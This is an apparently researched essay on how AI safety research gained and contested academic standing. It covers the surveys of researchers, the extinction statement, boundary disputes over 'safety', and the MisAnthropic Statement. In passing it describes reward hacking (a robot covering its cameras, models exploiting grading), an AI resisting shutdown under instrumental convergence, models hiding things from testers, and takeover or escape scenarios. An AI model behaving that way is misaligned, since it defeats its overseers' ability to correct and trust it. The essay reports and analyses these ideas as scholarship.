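Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell all assumed that AI researchers were the right people to ask. The worried side had appealed to these researchers as early as 2014, when the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* opened its case with "expert opinion", meaning a survey of top-cited AI scientists. Sceptics used the same standard to exclude people. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam noted that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all voiced alarm but that none of them was an AI researcher. He said readers should hear from "actual AI researchers" such as Etzioni.

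Scott Alexander answered him in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, complaining that people kept raising the standard for taking the risk seriously. Around 2007 they had told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it, and when Hawking and Gates did, they asked for specialists instead. So Alexander listed only well-cited professors and senior industry scientists, including Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). The list showed that some experts were worried, but not that they were typical, and some of the people on it weren't worried. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs. Alexander also warned that competing lists of experts exaggerated the dispute, since the leaders on both sides agreed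 that human-level AI was not close and that banning AI research would be foolish.

Yampolskiy does the opposite and excludes the AI researchers. He calls them the "Wrong Experts", because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. He thinks they also have a conflict of interest, since their salaries and stock options depend on AI developing without obstruction. He calls people who reject all concern about AI, even about systems already in use, "AI Risk Deniers" and compares them to climate change deniers. He considers "skeptic" a fair word for people who doubt only the danger from future superintelligence, because the evidence for that danger is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist.

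Yampolskiy has a point about expertise, and Grace and colleagues similarly concede that their respondents are not experts in forecasting. But the "scientific consensus" that the people he calls deniers contradict is largely a consensus of AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the work because they were already worried. He answers the objection that most AI researchers are unconcerned by saying that "you don't get to vote on reality", which is true but applies equally to his own consensus. His climate comparison also assumes that AI risk is as established as warming, which climate scientists have measured, when that is the point in dispute. To his credit, he declares his interest in seeing the field flourish, and he suggests handing the question to juries of scientists from other disciplines, which would at least stop each side from choosing its own judges.

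### From Puerto Rico to the extinction statement

Of the scientists worried about AI risk, Russell was the hardest to dismiss as an outsider, because about 1,200 universities taught from the AI textbook he had co-written. He had begun speaking about the risk by 2013, before Bostrom's book came out. He also presented it as a problem within AI research, writing that AI researchers would come to see control as central to their field, just as fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as one of the main problems of fusion. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, partly because its publication was "a crystallized proof" that leading scientists now considered the subject worth a book.

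In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. Sutton told the participants that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". All three of DeepMind's founders signed the institute's petition. Musk gave the institute $10 million, which Transcend says was for research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity". A computer scientist could support that aim, or apply for the money, without believing in an intelligence explosion.

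*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* went further in this direction the following year. Its six authors, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and used a cleaning robot as their main example. The robot might knock over a vase because nothing in its instructions mentions vases. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover its cameras. Machine learning researchers could run experiments on problems like these. The authors mentioned superintelligence but said that people could discuss accidents productively without it, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative. They thus separated the technical work somewhat from the worry that had inspired much of it, much as Tyndall chose a different description of science for each audience.

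The next change came in the spring of 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio said publicly that they were worried about AI. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing deep learning, the method behind modern AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. In May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* names Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, a California congressman and a former president of Estonia among the signatories. The statement was short enough that people who agreed about little else, including how likely extinction was,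 could sign it. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* describes the backlash, in which critics spoke of hysteria and science fiction, while Nature's editors and many AI ethics researchers objected that the talk of doom drew attention away from present harms.

### Status, evidence or money?

Early endorsements from eminent people did not end the dispute. Russell and Hawking were both issuing warnings by 2014, yet Ng was still comparing the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2017. Their support did make the subject harder to dismiss. In 2007 a sceptic could dismiss it as the concern of cranks, but by 2016 Etzioni felt he needed a survey to make his case.

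Funding explains academic interest better after 2015 than before. Musk's gift, and later the much larger sums from Open Philanthropy, help explain why a professor with no strong view on the subject might start a safety project. They don't explain why Hinton and Bengio took it up, since neither needed grants or a job. Yampolskiy also points out that the largest financial incentives in AI favoured building it without interruption.

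Better evidence is a good explanation for the shift in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio and the extinction statement all followed within six months. Researchers' forecasts also jumped at that time. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the date was 2059 in the summer of 2022. A year later, with ChatGPT in wide use, Grace and colleagues found that the date was 13 years earlier.

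But researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Capable models seem to have changed researchers' minds about when advanced AI would arrive much more than about how dangerous it would be. The median is a blunt measure, because people like round numbers and many could have revised their estimates without moving it. Still, the unchanged median suggests that a fair number of researchers were somewhat worried all along and kept it to themselves. Russell had that impression in 2015, when he wrote that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously".

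Status and evidence may together have drawn researchers to the subject. On this account, the new models persuaded a few very famous scientists, and once those scientists had spoken, others could admit to a worry they already had. By then, grants and *Concrete Problems* had given them a way to work on it. The dates fit this account but can't prove it, because the models and the endorsements appeared at almost the same time.

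### What researchers say when asked

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey remains the best-known source for what AI researchers think. In the wording people usually quote, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

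O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, thought that asking researchers for predictions hides their uncertainty and treats them as if they had privileged access to the future. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked people to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most, and sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a much smaller group to agree or disagree with nine statements to find out why experts disagree. The most recent figures, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, are forecasts from May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers.

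| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers posted online, 4% of those contacted | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk; 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer |
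| Field | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, 10% of those contacted | Agreement with statements about AI | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% said such risks are overstated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A standing panel of experts | Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

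AI Impacts has also run a newer wave of the survey, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Why the answers seem to conflict

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks. Their co-author Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers that the survey "suggests not". That conclusion is stronger than the survey question supports, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may quite reasonably name misinformation, which has already arrived, as the biggest worry. The survey could have produced the same result even if every researcher had put the risk at 5%. By the same reasoning, Grace and colleagues' median is weak evidence of how high extinction ranks among researchers' priorities.

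O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Because one answer could fall into up to three categories, these three together cover at most 8.4% of answers. That share is small, but so was the share for every other worry. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", and thinks the language of existential risk has spread from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into the mainstream.

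People can also be both hopeful and worried about AI. In the London survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

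Asking for a probability has its own problems. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered Grace's survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Wording can also change forecasts substantially. In the 2016 survey, according to AI Impacts, respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years when asked about it directly, but within 90 years when first asked about particular occupations. The extinction estimates were steadier, but every version of the question mentioned extinction and asked for a percentage, so people who would never have thought of extinction unprompted had to give a number, and 5% is an easy one to choose.

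The samples also differ. Grace's team wrote to people who had published at six selective venues, while O'Donovan's drew on people who had posted a paper in any of four areas of computer science, including social scientists who study AI and researchers who apply it in other fields. Most people invited to either survey did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the answers they analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

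A reader replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unworried researchers had not opened the survey. AI Impacts has a fairly good answer. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Most tellingly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have produced the figure. Other kinds of bias remain possible. Margaret Mitchell suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply, and Dietterich had refused because of the questions.

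Field's survey is too small to show how common each view is, but it helps to explain the divide. The respondents fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Overall, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and it is basic to the case for catastrophic risk. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better, but people who find the worry implausible may also not read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship with which Field was affiliated, and including them would strengthen the link between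 knowledge and worry whichever came first.

### Academia in late 2026

AI researchers no longer need to justify raising the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) opens by stating that the question has moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate". The study put Grace's extinction question to 241 language models. AAAI, whose panel wanted to reassure the public in 2009, has since surveyed 475 of its members. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of them prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing human-level AI directly.

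People who seek out the subject are much more alarmed than AI researchers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5% before anyone spoke, about three times the average among Grace's respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in the surveys' wording and the two years of AI progress between them.

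Some of the people most alarmed about AI now have the credentials that sceptics demanded in 2015. Forbes Australia (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported on that November's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control. Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. He and his co-authors illustrated this problem, called reward hacking, with a cleaning robot ten years earlier.

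Few of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would go so far. Even assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. A takeover need not kill anyone, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable, but they are far apart.

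## How have people in the field drawn and blurred its boundaries?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the example of a cleaning robot, which let machine learning researchers work on part of a worry about catastrophe without accepting the rest of it. People in the field have kept making such choices about how to present their work. Some blur the line between their research and better-established subjects, mostly by using the same vocabulary. Others distance the field from groups that might discredit it, such as effective altruists or, since November 2026, the AI company Anthropic. The leaders of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, have largely stopped managing appearances and tell the public that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

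### Catastrophe in technical language

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, quote a definition that blurs the field's boundaries. In a 2021 paper, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined machine learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The long tail of a statistical distribution contains its rare and extreme cases, and the two philosophers take "long-tail" here to mean roughly "catastrophic". Regular readers of LessWrong would recognize the allusion to extinction immediately, but a conference reviewer could miss it.

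This vocabulary helped researchers reach machine learning's conferences and students, but it leaves out much of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a stricter version of this approach, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in engineered systems and estimating how likely each one is. That definition includes testing whether a model copes with unfamiliar inputs, but it excludes attempts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, proposals to license large training runs, and Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give an AI reason to acquire resources. It therefore excludes the arguments that persuaded many people to take up AI safety. Technical language can also hide why researchers chose their problems, and a colleague who learns the motive later may feel misled.

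### "Safety" as a boundary object

The word "safety" blurs the field's boundaries because people who have never heard of long-tail risks also use it. Victor Zhenyi Wang argued in Tech Policy Press in September 2024 that AI safety is a boundary object, a shared term that each group interprets in its own way.

Wang compared two American policy documents. In its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the White House treated safety as keeping the risks of a system's ordinary use acceptably low, through measures such as independent audits, and counted discrimination among the harms. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was mainly meant to stop certain models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a developer could satisfy either document without satisfying the other.

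People with these different ideas of safety still cooperated. President Biden's 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI covered civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity and the training of models by foreign actors. Wang sees the order as the product of several communities, each with its own interpretation of safety. The order is better evidence of a boundary object than the shared word alone, because officials had to agree on a text and then act on it. But Star's standard also requires working arrangements between the groups. Star and Griesemer described such arrangements between the museum's trappers and zoologists, while Wang doesn't describe any between biosecurity specialists and civil rights lawyers. "AI safety" is a plausible boundary object, but nobody seems to have done the fieldwork to establish that it is one.

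By using the word, people worried about catastrophe gained a place in bills and orders that they would have struggled to get by talking only about extinction, but they lost control of what the word meant. Wang points out that American controls on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but that within a story about an AI cold war they also become a safety measure, because they limit who can train the most advanced models. Tension with China could itself raise the risk of catastrophe, and Wang thinks people lose sight of this trade-off when they describe the controls as protecting humanity.

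Critics can also use the field's vocabulary against it. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" The British and American governments have since removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

### A broad definition and a narrower habit

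Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research on biased algorithms often isn't counted as AI safety research, even though it fits a definition they expect many safety researchers would accept if asked. On this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, from the operative concept, which actually guides how they apply the term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the operative concept of AI safety is narrower than the Safety Conception and covers mainly catastrophic harms from future systems.

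Their evidence is mostly descriptions of the field, many by insiders. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum said they created it above all because misaligned AI "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". In a 2022 overview, the researcher Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, though he admitted that "AI safety" is vague enough to allow other readings. Even Wikipedia's article, which opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, adds that the field is "particularly concerned" with existential risks. By these descriptions, work on discrimination, privacy or the environmental impact of AI is marginal to the field at best.

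These quotations show what the field emphasises more clearly than what it excludes. A field can focus on one problem and still include others, and the Alignment Forum covers alignment, which is only part of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also cite Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and wrote that the fear of building uncontrollable agents motivates "technical AGI safety research". They take Ngo to be describing all of AI safety, but he may have meant one branch of it. Behaviour would test an operative concept better than definitions do. For example, someone could check how often safety fellowships admit people who study discrimination, and how often safety funders turn them down.

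Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to follow the broad definition. They think a narrow boundary leaves some harms with too little attention, because a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. They would also oppose a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. A funder who thinks extinction risk is neglected could reasonably object that a separate name makes work on it easier to find and support.

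The broad definition would also leave out some of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions about who may legitimately hold power through AI, or about justice for people it has already harmed, are not mainly about reducing harm. Some ethicists might therefore find only part of their work included in the merged field.

### Keeping effective altruism at a distance

People at Anthropic have tried to draw a boundary between themselves and part of their own history. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism. The connection to effective altruism became a liability after Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist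 who had invested in Anthropic, turned out to have committed one of the largest financial frauds in American history.

In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism". She said she did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme there.

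Other people found this hard to reconcile with what they knew. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later the funder Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) had reported in February that Anthropic had "quietly hired" Karnofsky in January to help with its safety strategy. Effective altruists pointed out that her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the movement's best-known giving pledge. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the published remarks gave a misleading picture, but also that almost anyone would look bad if a journalist picked out their worst quotations.

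Amodei later gave a better answer, comparing the relationship with effective altruism to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. This fits the record, since she and her brother donated to GiveWell in their twenties but have never publicly called themselves effective altruists.

There is little evidence that the distancing worked. In February 2026, after the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell, Spiked published a polemic by Orlowski (2026). *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* blamed the principles Anthropic had written for its AI model on effective altruism's "misanthropic, ultra-utilitarian" agenda. Such a hostile critic would probably have made the connection whatever Amodei had said, but her first answer annoyed people who might have defended the company.

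Dropping the label also doesn't remove the political risk, because some of it comes from the concern with safety itself. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. This also looks like an attempt to shed the association with effective altruism, though the evidence is weaker. The old name did not mention the movement, and the funder said the new one reflected its plans to work with many donors instead of mainly one couple. Whatever the motive, a new name can still weaken old associations, but this one did not mislead Orlowski, who mentioned the change in passing.

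### Rules for better research

People can also improve a field's standing by setting standards that its weaker work would fail. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, has given researchers from both camps a conventional place to present papers. Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a more demanding measure, a code of eight principles that journals, funders and companies could use to score safety research. One principle requires independent verification. Authors who cannot publish dangerous or commercially secret details would choose from four levels of disclosure. A good score would certify that outsiders can check the claims about an AI system, not that the system is safe.

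Navaie justifies the code by stressing how much alignment differs from ordinary machine learning. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do and are satisfied with a high average score, whereas alignment researchers have to show what a system will not do, even when someone is trying to provoke it or when it may be hiding something from its testers. A 99.9% success rate is not enough if the remaining 0.1% includes a catastrophe. Navaie therefore wants safety to look more like aircraft certification, whereas *Concrete Problems* had won researchers over by making it look like ordinary machine learning.

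The code has had only a small trial, in which scorers applied it to eight alignment papers. They agreed well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. People can evidently use the code consistently, but the trial could not show whether following it makes research more reliable. Navaie recognises that anyone who adopts such rules alone would be at a disadvantage to competitors, and suggests ways for institutions to adopt them together. Independent researchers who post on forums might find outside verification hardest to arrange, so the code could separate researchers partly by their resources.

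### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also said it had quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suited it. The main pledge was to pause unilaterally, which critics say Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.

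The organisers' campaign against Anthropic is expulsion in Gieryn's sense, because it targets a rival who claims the same label. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's competitors are also racing, but say that only Anthropic portrays itself as an AI safety company and profits from the reputation. They therefore object to the label as much as to the danger. Awkwardly, a company that had promised less would have escaped this particular criticism.

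Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers "rarely agree on anything about AI". They included Nate Soares, MIRI's president; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics; and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Some of the field's critics also signed, including Steven Pinker, Émile Torres and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

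The list of signatories is impressively broad because people could sign the text for different reasons. Soares believes that self-improving AI would probably be fatal, while Verdon presumably signed for some other reason, such as dislike of a company that wants so much power. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence that the signatories agree about catastrophe. The three Fields medallists and several law professors who signed can judge whether an AI company has kept its word, but they have no special knowledge of how it manages risk.

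The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. It had also published the 2023 statement on extinction, but heads of AI companies had signed that one. The centre's staff wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the centre's newsletter that it had led the effort. The first account made the protest sound more spontaneous than it was.

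An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms, telling Nolan that it had "sought to create a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. This explains why people who fear AI might build it anyway, but not why they would drop a commitment to pause. The signers could answer that competition itself weakens such commitments.

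Some of the harshest criticism came from safety researchers. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day the shares began trading. Adler and Coxon cannot speak for the whole field, and many safety researchers still work at Anthropic.

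Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, had complained that since its first safety policy Anthropic had focused on possible future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Adler and Coxon, by contrast, think Anthropic cares too little about catastrophe. Neither complaint noticeably deterred investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record.

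### Weirdness points and plain speaking

Members of the rationalist and effective altruist communities have argued for years about how much strangeness an audience will tolerate. In a 2014 post on LessWrong, Peter Hurford proposed that everyone has a limited supply of "weirdness points" and should use them carefully, so a person who wants strangers to take one unusual idea seriously should be conventional about other things, including clothes. On this view, a researcher warning a minister about extinction would be unwise to bring up insect suffering in the same meeting.

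Effective altruists who disliked Daniela Amodei's remarks to Wired argued that people who disown an unpopular label protect their own reputations but make the label worse for everyone who still uses it. The group's most successful members are then no longer visible as members.

MIRI chose to be blunt in public. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should halt the training of the most powerful models indefinitely and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next year MIRI put policy and communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders doubted that alignment research would succeed in time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller and got mixed reviews. MIRI reached a much larger audience this way than it had with its technical papers, but some colleagues thought the approach was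 putting people off.

Several of them said so in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a series of 17 interviews that FAR.AI published. The interviewer spoke to safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what mistakes the field had made.

| Mistake | Interviewees who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating poorly with the wider world | 6 |
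| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into being | 5 |
| Pushing views that are too extreme or weird | 4 |
| Deferring to a few leaders | 4 |

The complaint about theory mainly concerned Yudkowsky's early essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Alex Turner said people had trusted loose analogies and long chains of abstract reasoning without looking for ways to test them. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older research, saying theory was the best anyone could do before there were capable models to experiment on.

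Those who found the field insular differed on which outsiders it neglected. Two thought safety researchers had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, two wanted more contact with academia, and two said computer scientists undervalued other disciplines. Adam Gleave observed that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is both an ethical aim and a good test of alignment.

The interviewees disagreed about whether people in the field had gone too far or been too cautious in how they communicated. Four thought some had gone too far, and mentioned Yudkowsky's certainty that things will go wrong and the protest style of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. David Krueger thought people were too frightened of sentences like "AI might take over", which he thought got attention and expressed the concern clearly.

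These counts come from a small and unrepresentative sample. The interviewer looked for varied opinions and backgrounds, but also for senior people who were easy to reach, and all the interviewees took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Not every topic came up in every conversation, so the eight who did not complain about theory may still have agreed with the nine who did. Most seriously, nobody from MIRI took part, so the organisation that many interviewees criticised had little chance to answer. The interviewer had approached some of its staff, but none were available.

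The case for respectability is that officials and professors lack the time to check most arguments themselves, so they rely on credentials and manner and can easily ignore an alarming claim from an odd messenger. People can also support much of what the field's researchers want, such as independent audits and tests before release, without believing that AI threatens extinction. Gleave pointed out that AI ethicists want the same things. Ben Cottier, another interviewee, warned that polarisation "leads to less action". *Concrete Problems* is the best example of the respectable approach working.

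The case for candour is that audits may not be enough. A minister who hears only about audits may reasonably conclude that nobody is very worried, and plan accordingly. The surveys also suggest that a fair number of AI researchers were somewhat worried for years before many said so in public, and each one who kept quiet made it harder for the next to speak. Soares argued in 2025 that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who sound embarrassed by their own warning invite others to dismiss it. His evidence was largely his own conversations, and he had a book to promote, but the point is plausible. Concealment can also fail, as it did after the Wired interview, and people then trust the speaker less on other subjects.

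Candour seems the better policy for what researchers believe about the risk, because officials can't weigh an opinion that nobody has told them. Researchers can be candid without claiming more certainty than they have, and overconfidence was what the interviewees disliked in Yudkowsky. The advice about weirdness points is more useful for everything else, such as jargon. Two of the interviewees complained about terms like "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and "HPMOR", the initials of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Researchers could drop both terms without hiding anything.

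## What do critics say about the field's origins, and do their arguments hold?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from other researchers who were also trying to protect society from AI. These critics thought the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety had clashed before, but the dispute over the letter drew wider attention to the split.

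Critics have traced the field's ideas to eugenics, accused its researchers of groupthink, dismissed its literature as speculation, and argued that its warnings distract people from present harms. They often object to the researchers' claims and to their community together. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, complains that Nick Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how such a program would come to exist. This is a fair challenge to Bostrom's argument. Grba also calls psychological maturity "chronically iffy" among computer scientists and people in the tech industry, but even if that were true, it would not make Bostrom wrong.

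### How separate are the two camps?

Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University measured the split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, nine on machine learning or language processing in general and three on ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those not really about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5%, which had both, as mixed. They classified each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

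They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The divide is real, because the figure would be about 50% if people in two camps of similar size chose their co-authors at random.

The divide between safety and ethics researchers is probably less stark than the 83.1% figure suggests, because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed inside their own camp. These percentages fit the overall 83.1% exactly if every collaboration counted was between two people with a definite camp. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. A mixed record doesn't prove that someone belongs to both communities, since a safety paper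 may simply use a word from the ethics list. Still, a measure of separation should show how the mixed authors collaborate, since they make up about half the network.

A small number of prolific authors connect the camps. The best-connected 1% are on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9%, so most of this concentration is typical of academic networks. They have better evidence that the camps are far apart, since only 16.9% of safety researchers and ethics researchers can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

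"Safety" in this study also includes work on robustness and explainability, so it covers much more than catastrophic risk. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, uses a narrower definition. Among 69,290 papers from ten conferences, it counts 2,182 safety papers, of which only 28 dealt with controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Much of the work on those subjects appears on forums and as preprints, which both studies left out. The bibliometric evidence therefore shows a divide among conference researchers but shows little about the community that grew up around LessWrong.

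Bristow and colleagues call the two-camp picture a "false binary". They think views on AI are too varied to fit two camps, and that the picture discourages people from speaking when they wrongly believe nobody else on their side agrees with them. Even the pause letter doesn't divide people neatly. Roytburg and Miller cite the broad support for a pause as evidence that the two communities both worry about unrestrained AI development.

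### Does it matter where an idea came from?

Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make the best-known argument about the field's origins. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people through technology. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

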